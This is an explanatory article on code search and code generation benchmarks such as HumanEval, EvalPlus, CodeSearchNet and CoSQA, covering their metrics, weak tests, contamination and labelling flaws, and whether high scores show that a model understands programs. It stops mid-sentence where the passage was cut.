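# Benchmarks for code search and code generation, and how far they measure understanding of programs

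## What code benchmarks score, and what understanding a program would mean

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use them to compare language models, which are systems that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text, including code. They test models on code in two main ways. In code search, the model receives a description in ordinary words and has to find a matching function among many existing ones. A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and usually returns a result. In code generation, the model has to write the function itself from a description.

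A model can score well on code search or code generation because it understands what programs do. It can also earn points because a function's wording gives away its purpose, or because the answer was in its training data, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Finding a function and writing one

*Code Search* (Di Grazia and Pradel, 2022) surveys 30 years of research on code search. A developer types a query such as "read file line by line" and gets back a ranked list of functions exactly as other programmers wrote them, whereas a code generator may produce code that nobody has written before. Much of the difficulty of search is that queries and the relevant code often use different words. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the query "read JSON data" (JSON is a common data format). A correct result might be a function called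 `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`, which shares only the word "JSON" with the query.

The standard format for code generation benchmarks comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each problem gives the model a function's first line, which fixes its name and inputs, and a docstring, which is a short description of the function. The model writes the rest. One of the easiest problems, `incr_list`, has the docstring "Return list with elements incremented by 1", followed by two examples, and can be solved in a single line of Python. The benchmark's software runs each finished function on an average of 7.7 tests and counts it as correct only if every output is right. The largest Codex model solved `incr_list` on 90% of its attempts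 and a problem asking for the sum of all odd elements in even positions of a list on 17%.

Running the code deliberately departed from earlier practice. Researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. But a correct program can look nothing like the reference, and changing a single character can alter what a program does. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than its correct ones.

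### What a program does, and how little of it a test can see

Program semantics is what a program does on every possible input, as opposed to how its text looks. Code is unusual among the things people search for because its meaning is definite, fixed by the specification of the programming language, as Di Grazia and Pradel point out. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) treats a program's meaning as the function that takes each input to its output. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a finer definition, the collection of all the program's traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the program passes through on one input. Two sorting programs that use different methods have the same meaning under the first definition but different meanings under the second. Most code benchmarks check only outputs,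 so they can at best measure semantics in the first sense.

Even that is out of reach for a finite set of tests. Here is a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for i in range(1, len(xs) - 1):
        best = max(best, xs[i])
    return best
```

Suppose the benchmark contains three tests: `[3, 1, 2]` should give 3, `[4, 9, 2]` should give 9, and `[7]` should give 7. The function passes all three but is still wrong, because its loop stops one position early and skips the last element. On `[1, 2, 3]` it returns 2. Programmers call this an off-by-one error, and here it changes the result only when the largest number comes last.

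More tests would help. A random list of five different numbers has its largest in last place one time in five, so three such lists would miss the error about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and fifty would almost certainly catch it. But other errors appear on only one input in a million, and no test suite can cover every input. A list of ten 32-bit whole numbers alone has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values. Each test specifies the correct behaviour for one input, and the benchmark's designers have to hope that a program that is correct on the inputs they chose is also correct on the rest.

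That hope has failed on HumanEval. Problem 58 is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the common elements but, in its last line, converts the sorted list to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The numbers still came out in the right order on HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`. In principle one could prove a program correct for all inputs, but Liu and colleagues consider a general prover for arbitrary problems too hard to build, so benchmarks rely on tests instead.

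Code search benchmarks are looser still, because they usually don't run any code. People read a query and a function and judge from the text whether the function answers the query. For the CodeSearchNet challenge of 2019, Husain and colleagues had programmers grade each result from 0 (totally irrelevant) to 3 (exact match), and told them that they need not be certain the code was correct. This instruction is sensible for a search engine, because a developer who wants something to adapt can fix a loop that stops early. But it also makes the faulty `largest` above an excellent answer to the query "find the maximum of a list", and a model that ranked it first would get full marks without having to work out what the loop does.

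### The measures

Search benchmarks score a ranked list. The simplest common measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct result. If the first correct function is at ranks 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Results after the first correct one don't affect the MRR. Recall@k is the share of all correct results that appear among the first k. If each of the three queries has only one correct function, their Recall@3 is two thirds.

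Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, uses graded judgements such as those on the 0-to-3 scale. Each result contributes its grade divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its rank, so good results count for less the further down they come. A list with the grades 3, 0 and 2 has a total of 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.00. The best order of the same results, 3, 2, 0, has a total of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. NDCG is the first total divided by the second, 4.00/4.26 = 0.94. (A second version of the formula replaces each grade g by 2^g − 1 and gives 0.96 for the same list, so two papers' figures may not be comparable.) The list scores 0.94 even though the function in second place is irrelevant. NDCG also depends on knowing the grade of every result, and in a collection of millions of functions, people have graded only a small fraction.

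For generation the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes all the tests for a problem. Kulal and colleagues had already used it in 2019, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but HumanEval made it popular, along with a better way of estimating it. One generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, counts the c that pass, and computes

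pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. With 3 correct programs out of 10, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. An obvious shortcut would be to take the 30% success rate and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased. They generated 200 programs per problem to keep the noise down.

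The meaning of a pass@k score depends a good deal on k. In the example, a model that is wrong seven times out of ten has a pass@5 of 0.92. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and about 70% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues describe the second figure as the result of letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Someone with a good set of tests can pick programs in roughly the same way, but most people using a code assistant don't have one. Pass@1 is better evidence that a model can tell what its own program does, because with a large k a model can score higher by varying its guesses widely.

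### Four ways a score can mislead

A personality test yields a number, but nobody can check that number against a person's actual extraversion the way one checks a height. Psychologists therefore ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a model's capabilities as constructs that nobody can measure directly, and adopts two checks that Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a plain keyword matcher, which doesn't analyze what code does, scored about as well as the best models on a search benchmark, the benchmark would fail the second check as a measure of understanding, though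 it might still be useful for building search engines.

Few benchmark builders do this carefully. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half (53.4%) came with any argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Error estimates matter because a score near 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of problems alone, so a two-point lead means very little.

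With code, a score and real understanding can come apart in four ways.

A model may rely on surface cues, features of the text such as a function's name or a comment that hint at what the code does without determining it. This has happened with ordinary language. Bender and Koller recount that BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao then added items that negated one part of the originals, so that the telltale words no longer indicated the right answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance. The function name `sort_by_date` is an even stronger hint than anything in that dataset, but a programmer can give that name to a function that sorts by size.

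The tests may be weak or wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval scores with a tool they named EvalPlus. For each problem, they had ChatGPT read the reference solution and propose about 30 tricky inputs, which a program then altered at random to make about a thousand more. They ran every model's solution alongside the reference and counted any difference in output as a failure. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 by their count to 764. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, and some models changed places in the ranking. They also found faulty reference solutions in 18 of the 164 problems. One, for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Errors in a benchmark can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it. A vague docstring can also lower it, when a model reads the docstring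 in a reasonable way that the tests do not allow for. Researchers now tend to use the larger test suite as standard. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), for example, still draws its problems from HumanEval but checks the answers with EvalPlus.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. The precaution worked only for models trained before HumanEval came out in 2021, which put its problems on the public internet. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, considers HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version, likely contaminated. Bean and colleagues note that scores can also be inflated without copying, even if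 every developer acts in good faith, because a field that spends years trying to raise one score keeps the methods that happen to suit that benchmark.

Lastly, the tasks may be unlike real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. A HumanEval problem asks for one short, standalone function and states its purpose. Programmers mostly change code that other people wrote, in systems too large to read through, and have to care about things that output tests don't measure, such as security. Kadam reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects, leading models produced code that worked but was insecure on about four tasks in ten.

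HumanEval no longer separates strong models. *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts frontier models at 95% or above and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the dataset. Codex scored 28.8% only five years earlier. Models have plainly become far better at writing short functions since then, and none of the four problems is a reason to doubt that. The problems concern the further inference that a model understands programs because it writes short functions that pass.

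### When would a model count as understanding a program?

A workable definition of semantic understanding is the ability to tell what a program does from its logic, shown by answers that stay correct when the wording changes and when the inputs are new. A model that explains a function correctly but goes wrong once someone renames the variables was relying on the names. If it solves a famous problem but fails on a new one of the same difficulty, it probably solved the first from memory.

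A check of this kind exposed a weakness in Codex that its overall score did not show. Chen and colleagues wrote docstrings that chained simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string". The pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added step. They remark that a human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain six, so Codex lacked a general ability to combine the steps. The result is dated, since Codex is a 2021 model, but the design of the check is still useful.

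Some philosophers and linguists object that no amount of correct behaviour can settle the question. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Searle argued that the answers look like understanding to an outsider, but no understanding is involved. Bender and Koller apply a related argument to language models. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They argue that it could not succeed, because the text of the programs does not contain the information about how to execute them. They make an exception for the unit tests in public code, which pair inputs with outputs. A learner able to recognise them as such would have partial access to meaning.

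In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much such tests could teach a learner. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. If every expression keeps one value wherever it appears, the learner can recover the semantics completely by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string equal to it. Real programming languages, however, have variables, whose values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages with such context-dependent values for which no finite number of questions is enough. This result concerns perfect recovery of every language in the family, a very high standard. A model could fall well short of it and still follow ordinary Python correctly.

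The other way to answer the objection is to examine a model's internal activations. Jin and Rinard trained a small model on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. In the training text, each program came after five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new grid pairs. Jin and Rinard then fitted small classifiers, called probes, to the model's activations as it wrote, to see whether they could recover the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it after each command. The best probe scored 82.3%, and in the second half of training the probes improved in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

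Jin and Rinard also tested whether the activations hold only a record of the commands, leaving the probe to do the interpreting. They assigned the commands different meanings and trained new probes to recover the states that would follow from those meanings. If the activations were only a record, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones, but they did worse. The experiment makes it hard to maintain that predicting the next word can never produce a representation of what a program does. It shows less about commercial models, since this version of Karel had five commands and no loops or conditions, and the grid pairs supplied the kind of input and output that Bender and Koller had left out of their Java example.

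Benchmark scores almost never come with internal evidence of this sort, so in practice the argument has to rely on behaviour. Bender and Koller's own criterion for code is also behavioural: a system that has learned the semantics of a programming language knows how to execute code in it. One can object that an ordinary Python interpreter meets that standard perfectly and nobody credits it with understanding, so perhaps understanding requires more than execution, such as a grasp of what the program is for. But the lower standard is already demanding for a language model, which has no built-in interpreter, and researchers can design tests that a model is less likely to pass by accident. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), the model receives a program and a written set of rules for a small programming language, and has to predict whether the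 program runs or breaks one of the rules. In one version, the rules swap the usual meanings of the symbols, so that plus subtracts and "less than" means "greater than", and a model that relies on the usual meanings will get those programs wrong.

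## The CodeSearchNet challenge of 2019

In 2019, GitHub and Microsoft Research launched CodeSearchNet, a collection of about six million functions with an accompanying code search competition. GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* explains that the company had started using machine learning to improve its code search but could not measure progress because no standard dataset for the task existed. Weights & Biases, which hosted the competition's leaderboard, described the release in *Sudo Write Me a Program* as the "ImageNet for Code", after the collection of labelled photographs that had driven progress in image recognition.

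The release contains two tests, which people often confuse. The model that scored best on one did worse than a much simpler model on the other.

### Building the corpus

Training a neural network takes far more examples than Husain and colleagues could pay experts to label, so they used the documentation that programmers had already written for their functions. They took public GitHub repositories, left out forks (copies of other repositories) and kept only projects that at least one other project used. They sorted these by stars and forks and removed any whose licence did not explicitly allow redistribution. They then used a parser called TreeSitter to extract the functions written in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, and a text pattern to extract any documentation. This produced 6,452,446 functions, 2,326,976 of them with documentation. 73% of the PHP functions had documentation,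 but under 9% of the JavaScript ones did.

Because documentation is usually longer than a search query, Husain and colleagues kept only the first paragraph of each description, which removed most of the detail about arguments and return values. They dropped descriptions of fewer than three tokens (words or symbols). They also dropped functions of fewer than three lines, since many functions that short are unfinished or just return a stored value. They removed functions with "test" in their names, constructors, and routine methods such as Java's `toString`. Finally, they kept only one copy of each set of identical or nearly identical functions.

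Removing copies guards against contamination. For the same reason, the project put all the code from any one repository into a single portion of the data (training, validation or test), according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. Some overlap seems to have remained. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karaman and Akarsu that found 15–25% near-duplication between test and training examples in data of this type.

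About two million pairs of description and function remained. Husain and colleagues describe a split of 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. *Learning Deep Semantic Model for Code Search Using CodeSearchNet Corpus* (Wu and Yan, 2022) gives counts that put about 91% of the pairs in the training set and roughly 100,000 pairs in the test set.

### The docstring test and the challenge

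In the docstring test, the model receives the documentation of one function and has to find that function among 999 distractors. The score is MRR, and a random ordering would get less than 0.01. The right answer is the function that the documentation came from, so nobody judges relevance.

The README includes an example from the test portion. The description is "Extracts video ID from URL" and the function is `get_vid_from_url`, with a parameter named `url`. The code given to the models omits the docstring but keeps the names. Very few of 999 arbitrary functions will have anything to do with video addresses, so matching "URL" and connecting "vid" with "video" is almost enough to identify the right one. A model doesn't need to work out that the function tries four patterns for YouTube links in turn. Husain and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that the same person often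 writes the documentation and the code at the same time, and so tends to use the same words in both. People who search don't know those words. Some of the descriptions are also out of date or not in English.

The challenge uses 99 queries that resemble real searches. Husain and colleagues started with common Bing searches that often led people to click through to code. They added rephrased questions from StaQC, an earlier dataset taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and removed searches for an exact function name such as `tf.gather_nd`.

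Six million functions were too many to grade by hand for each of the 99 queries, so Husain and colleagues used their baseline models together with ElasticSearch, a widely used keyword search engine, to select ten functions per query in each language. Volunteers who knew the language well then graded these functions from 0 to 3. They saw one query and one function at a time, in random order, with a link to the original code. They gave 4,026 grades in all.

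The challenge uses two versions of NDCG as its score. "Within" is calculated on only the functions that have grades, while "All" is calculated on the whole corpus, where a function without a grade adds nothing to the score.

### The baselines and their training

All the neural baselines use joint embedding. One encoder turns the query into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, and a separate encoder for each programming language does the same for functions. The search engine returns the functions whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can compute the embeddings of all the functions in advance, which makes the method fast enough for a large collection.

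The baselines differ in how they process the text. The simplest, the neural bag of words, learns an embedding for each word and pools the embeddings, for instance by averaging, so word order has no effect. A convolutional network processes short runs of neighbouring words, and a recurrent network processes the text one word at a time in both directions. In a self-attention model, the representation of each word can depend on every other word in the text. BERT and later language models are also based on self-attention. Names are split into pieces before any of the baselines process them, so `camelCase` becomes "camel" and "case".

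In training, the model receives a set of descriptions with their functions. For each description, it computes the inner product with every function in the set by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then raises *e* to the power of each inner product and divides the right function's value by the total to get its share. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, averaged over all descriptions. Reducing the loss raises the inner products of matching pairs relative to those of mismatched pairs. Suppose there are three functions, and the right one has an inner product of 2 while the others have 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the right function has a share of 0.67 and the loss is 0.41.

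The wrong functions are just those that belong to other descriptions in the set. Most of them concern unrelated topics, so a model can lower its loss considerably by recognising the topic of a description. The docstring test has the same weakness.

### Why the winner changed

Self-attention had the highest average MRR on the docstring test, at 0.70, against 0.62 for bag of words. On the 99 queries, bag of words did better than self-attention, and keyword search with default settings was competitive with all the neural models. The table gives the MRR and the "All" version of NDCG from Husain and colleagues. The last column gives the baseline scores from the public leaderboard, as listed in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (Al-Hossami and Shaikh, 2022).

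| System | Docstring test (MRR) | 99 queries (NDCG, "All") | Leaderboard baseline (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0.701 | 0.113 | 0.240 |
| Convolutional network | 0.621 | 0.108 | 0.165 |
| Bag of words | 0.617 | 0.164 | 0.340 |
| Recurrent network | 0.426 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Keyword search | – | 0.205 | – |

The two sets of NDCG figures are far apart. Husain and colleagues mention that their models underperformed when the index used to look up nearby embeddings was too coarse, which may be the reason. The neural models rank in the same order in both columns, so the reversal holds for either set. Keyword search, however, beats every neural model in the paper's own figures but would fall behind bag of words and self-attention in the leaderboard's. The "Within" scores are also closer, at 0.252 for the convolutional network, 0.247 for bag of words and 0.211 for self-attention.

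Self-attention's lead over bag of words on the docstring test is smaller and less consistent when the six languages are scored separately. The reported averages are 0.70 and 0.62, but the plain means of the six scores are 0.56 and 0.52. Bag of words scores higher on JavaScript and Ruby, the two languages with the least documented code. The reported 0.70 is higher than self-attention's score in any single language (its best is 0.69, for Python). Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) explain in *CodeBERT* that this "average" comes from searching candidates in all six languages at once.

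Husain and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The first is that bag of words is particularly good at matching keywords, which seems to be crucial for search. The success of ElasticSearch supports this. The second, which agrees with an earlier study by Cambronero and colleagues, is that documentation is a poor match for the real search task. If so, the self-attention model used its greater capacity to learn how programmers phrase docstrings, and little of that carried over to Bing queries.

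Either way, a high MRR on the docstring test is weak evidence that a model understands code, since it did not even predict which model would be better at search. The 99 queries also look doubtful as a test of understanding if a keyword engine can compete on them. This second inference needs care, though, because keyword search's NDCG of 0.205 was low. It left room for a model that understood programs to score higher, and the 2019 baselines may not have been such models. Husain and colleagues thought that existing search methods worked mainly from the names of variables and functions and made no explicit use of control flow or data flow. Later experiments test this directly by removing the names.

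### Who graded what

The grades are few and unevenly spread across languages. Python has 2,089, more than half the total, while Go has 166, fewer than two per query. Only 11 of the Go grades are a 3, the grade for an exact match, so at least 88 of the 99 queries have no known exact match in Go. JavaScript, PHP and Ruby have a little over 300 grades each, and Java has 823. The average over the six languages still gives Go the same weight as Python.

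In some languages, most of the proposed functions never received a grade. Ten proposals for each of 99 queries in six languages make 5,940 query-function pairs. Since 891 pairs received more than one grade, the 4,026 grades cover at most 3,135 different pairs, a little over half of the total.

Husain and colleagues measured the volunteers' agreement on those 891 pairs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used the squared version, in which confusing a 0 with a 3 counts nine times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1. The result was 0.47, which they call moderate. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. "How to determine if a string is a valid word" could refer to a dictionary or to the rules of some file format. Volunteers also differed over whether to mark down code that worked but was slow, insecure or hard to read,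 and over functions that relied on helper functions defined elsewhere. A benchmark whose graders disagree this much can still separate good systems from bad ones, but small differences between systems mean little, especially over 99 queries.

The scores of later systems are also subject to what information retrieval researchers call pooling bias. People graded only what an initial pool of systems had found, in this case the baselines and ElasticSearch, so the scores favour systems that find similar functions. Suppose a new model ranks a perfect but ungraded function first and a function with a grade of 3 second. Under "All", the ungraded function counts as zero, and if the query has no other graded functions, the NDCG is (3/1.58)/3 = 0.63. A system that ranks the graded function first gets 1.00.

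Husain and colleagues knew about this problem and reported "Within" for that reason. In the example, "Within" would ignore the ungraded function and give the new model 1.00. It would give the same score if the ungraded function were useless, so the score doesn't show whether the new model has found something good. The only real remedy is to grade what new systems find. GitHub announced in 2019 that it wanted to add queries, languages and annotations over the following months, but the README that marks the end of the competition still describes 99 queries in six languages.

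Pooling bias is a poor explanation for the reversal among the baselines, because all of them contributed to the pool. It is a more serious concern for later models that search differently.

### "Convert int to string"

The proposed results commonly included functions that did the opposite of what the query asked. For example, the query "convert int to string" returned `stringToInt`. Husain and colleagues call this a problem of directionality and take it as a sign that the baselines have trouble with meaning. They do not report how often it happened.

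The bag-of-words model, which was the best neural baseline on the real queries, cannot avoid this error. The queries "convert int to string" and "convert string to int" contain the same words, so they have the same embedding and return the same results. Unless one function can do both conversions, the top result is wrong for at least one of the queries. The function names don't help, because `stringToInt` and `intToString` also split into the same three words. The code inside the two functions differs, but the model can't use that difference to choose between them because it ignores the order of the words in the query.

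A model that takes account of word order could in principle get the direction right. But training did little to teach this, because a random set of functions seldom includes the inverse of the correct one. For the same reason, the docstring test almost never penalises a model for getting the direction wrong.

Much newer models have a related weakness. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) added wrong versions of the right function to the search pool. They had language models write 939 Python tasks, each with a correct function, a set of tests and up to four copies of the function with one small error each, such as swapped arguments or a wrong comparison. They ran all the code to confirm that the correct functions passed their tests and that each altered copy failed at least one. The best of the 24 systems they compared, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, had the correct function among its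 first ten results for every query but ranked it first for only 33.1% of queries. Choosing at random between a correct function and four altered copies would give 20%.

In the four leading systems, between 91.5% and 99.4% of the wrong first results were altered copies of the right function. The systems were therefore nearly perfect at identifying what a function is about, but only somewhat better than chance at telling whether it works. Kapoor and Khan point out that CodeSearchNet and similar benchmarks can't detect this weakness because they plant no such copies. The figures apply only where the pool contains a faulty near-copy, and Kapoor and Khan don't estimate how often that happens in practice. A single wrong comparison is also a subtler fault than a conversion in the wrong direction, so modern systems may well handle the original int-to-string case.

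### What later papers reported

CodeBERT (2020) applied BERT's approach to code. Feng and colleagues trained it on CodeSearchNet's training data to fill in hidden words and to spot words that another model had swapped in, then tuned it for search in each language separately. It reached a mean MRR of 0.760 on the docstring test, compared with 0.563 for the 2019 self-attention baseline. RoBERTa, which has the same size and design but was pre-trained only on ordinary text, reached 0.697 after the same tuning. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require pre-training on code, which fits the suspicion that the docstring test is largely about words.

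Feng and colleagues call MRR over 999 distractors the official evaluation metric, although the competition's leaderboard used NDCG on the 99 queries. They give no results for those queries, so their paper doesn't show whether CodeBERT would have beaten bag of words on them. They probably used MRR partly for convenience, because GitHub kept the human grades private while the competition ran, whereas anyone could compute MRR themselves. *Multimodal Representation for Neural Code Search* (2021) says that competitors used MRR before they submitted an entry and that the competition then applied NDCG.

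*GraphCodeBERT* (2020) made the docstring test harder. It removed descriptions that were not in English, contained web links or were otherwise unsuitable, and replaced the 1,000 candidates with all the functions in the validation and test data, which ranged from 4,360 for Ruby to 52,660 for PHP. The score for bag of words fell from 0.518 to 0.189, while CodeBERT's fell only from 0.760 to 0.693. This is some evidence that the newer models had learned more than keyword matching, which works badly when many functions share the same keywords. However, the recurrent network's score rose from 0.258 to 0.338. A larger pool of candidates can't by itself make a search easier, so the filtering or a difference in training must also have affected the scores.

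GraphCodeBERT's main addition was data flow, a graph that records where the value of each variable comes from. This information about what a program does raised the MRR by only two points, from 0.693 to 0.713. One example suggests that data flow can matter more than this average shows. A function computes the sum of an array as `a` and the mean as `b`, and returns `a`. The model had to judge whether the description "Return sum value of an array" fits. When the last line was changed to `return b`, which made the description false, the model's estimated probability of a match fell from 0.66 to 0.46 with data flow, but only from 0.87 to 0.86 without it. The model's developers picked this single example to illustrate their method, but it tests whether a model follows the program's logic, which ordinary docstring queries test only by accident.

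Bag-of-words models stayed at the top of the leaderboard. Wu and Yan took first place with an NDCG of 0.384, against 0.340 for the original bag-of-words baseline. Their model used improved pooling and deliberately difficult training examples, but they kept a bag-of-words encoder for its efficiency. Al-Hossami and Shaikh, who left out entries without a publication or public code, found no self-attention entry that scored above the self-attention baseline's 0.240. An entry that used code structure, representing functions by paths through their syntax trees, scored 0.148. Pooling bias in the relevance annotations may have lowered the scores of such systems. Even so, two years of competition produced no public evidence that a model did well on the 99 queries by analysing programs.

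GitHub has since closed the competition, published the grades and the volunteers' comments, and archived the repository, which was last changed on 31 January 2022. The corpus and the docstring test are still in use. *XSearch* (2026) reports MRR on CodeSearchNet, using sets the same size as those in GraphCodeBERT's filtered version. According to Xue and colleagues, CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of the text in CoIR, a prominent collection of code search benchmarks. They add that CodeBERT and several of its successors were also trained on this data, and that many newer search models are built on those models. Feng and colleagues trained CodeBERT only on the training portion, but such overlap makes it harder to know whether a high score would carry over to unfamiliar code. Other researchers worked on the queries and labels, and replaced docstrings with questions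 that people had typed.

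## CoSQA, CoSQA+ and CoIR, which replaced the queries and labels

Programmers write docstrings for people who are already reading the code, and many of the docstrings in CodeSearchNet look nothing like search queries. *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined the 394,471 Java descriptions in CodeSearchNet's training data. Over a third had features that rarely occur in real queries, such as HTML tags, web addresses or a row of equals signs. The true share of unsuitable text is probably much higher. When two developers rated a sample of the descriptions by how likely anyone would be to use them as queries, 79% got the lowest score.

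Sun and colleagues cleaned the data in two stages. The first used fixed rules to delete HTML tags and remarks in parentheses, and to discard any description that contained a web address or a documentation tag, was not in English, ended in a question mark or had no more than two words. A sentence such as "Use of this property requires Java 6" passes all these rules, although few people would search for it. The second stage therefore used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the sentence from them. Sun and colleagues trained it on 168,779 Stack Overflow question titles that began with "how to", so it makes larger errors when it rebuilds sentences unlike those titles. A clustering algorithm divided the descriptions into two groups by the size of these errors, and Sun and colleagues kept the group with small errors.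 Just under half of the pairs (192,031) passed both stages.

Search models improved when trained on the cleaned data. For DeepCS, an early neural search model, MRR rose by an average of 19.2% over three sets of human-checked queries. On the Java queries from the CodeSearchNet challenge, its MRR rose from 0.407 to 0.512. Training on a random selection of 192,031 pairs lowered MRR to 0.376, so the gain came from the choice of pairs. This supports Husain and colleagues' suspicion that documentation is a poor substitute for queries. But docstrings also share vocabulary with the code, a weakness that cleaning can't remove.

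### Real queries, labelled by eye

*CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), released a year earlier, takes its queries from real searches containing the word "python" in the logs of Microsoft's Bing. More than 100 keywords, such as "difference" and "debug", were used to remove searches that a function could not answer. For each remaining query, a CodeBERT model picked the most similar Python function in CodeSearchNet. More than 100 people with programming knowledge then judged whether the function answered the query, with at least three people judging each pair. This produced 20,604 labelled pairs, compared with 99 queries in the CodeSearchNet challenge.

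The annotators had to read the code but not run it, and the guidelines were generous. One example pairs a query about measuring the distance between two points with a function that returns `dx**2 + dy**2`, the square of the distance. For points 3 apart in one direction and 4 in the other, the function returns 25 instead of 5. The guidelines present this as a correct answer on the grounds that squared distance is another kind of distance.

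Some of CoSQA's labels are wrong. Xue and colleagues checked 80 of its test pairs by hand and judged 37.5% to be clearly mislabelled and another 22.5% to be weak matches. For the query "how to make seconds to time in python", the answer marked correct is `time2seconds`, which does the opposite, so a model that gets the direction right loses points. Search models in the CodeSearchNet challenge also confused conversions with their inverses. A sample of 80 leaves a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and Xue and colleagues were promoting a benchmark of their own, but even half their estimate would be serious for a test of 500 queries.

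CoSQA also leaves the docstrings inside the functions that the model searches. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their best model on different parts of the functions. Its MRR was 0.647 with the whole function and 0.529 with only the docstring, which was higher than with only the body (0.434) or only the line with the function's name and parameters (0.427). Real queries are harder to match than docstrings, but a model can still rely largely on comparing the query with the English in the docstring.

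### CoSQA+ and labelling by running tests

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoSQA+*, kept CoSQA's queries and replaced its labels. They objected that people who only read code tend to judge it by superficial features, and that a benchmark with one correct function per query doesn't resemble real searching. They surveyed 200 Python programmers, most of them students, who estimated that 63% of their own queries have several suitable answers.

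Gong and colleagues' main example is the query "text removing illegal charcater in python" (the misspelling is the searcher's). The query doesn't define an illegal character, and they show eight functions that fit it under different readings. One removes everything outside the basic ASCII character set, one removes characters that file names can't contain, and another removes punctuation. Given `café?`, the first returns `caf?` and the second returns `café`. A benchmark that accepts only one of these functions penalises a model for choosing another, however well the model understands the code.

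When a query has several correct answers, MRR is a poor measure because it ignores every correct answer after the first. Gong and colleagues instead use mean average precision (MAP), the mean of the average precision over all queries. For each correct function in the ranking, one calculates the share of results down to that rank that are correct. The average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of correct functions. If a model ranks a query's three correct functions 1st, 4th and 6th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. A model that ranks them 1st, 2nd and 3rd gets 1.00. Both models have a reciprocal rank of 1. CoSQA+ counts only the first ten results when calculating MAP.

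To find candidates, Gong and colleagues took the Python functions in CodeSearchNet that have at least one input and return a value. Three embedding models, including CodeBERT, scored their similarity to each query, and the 20 functions with the highest average score went forward. This gave 412,080 pairs, far too many for people to label. The language model DeepSeek-V3 did it instead, in several steps:

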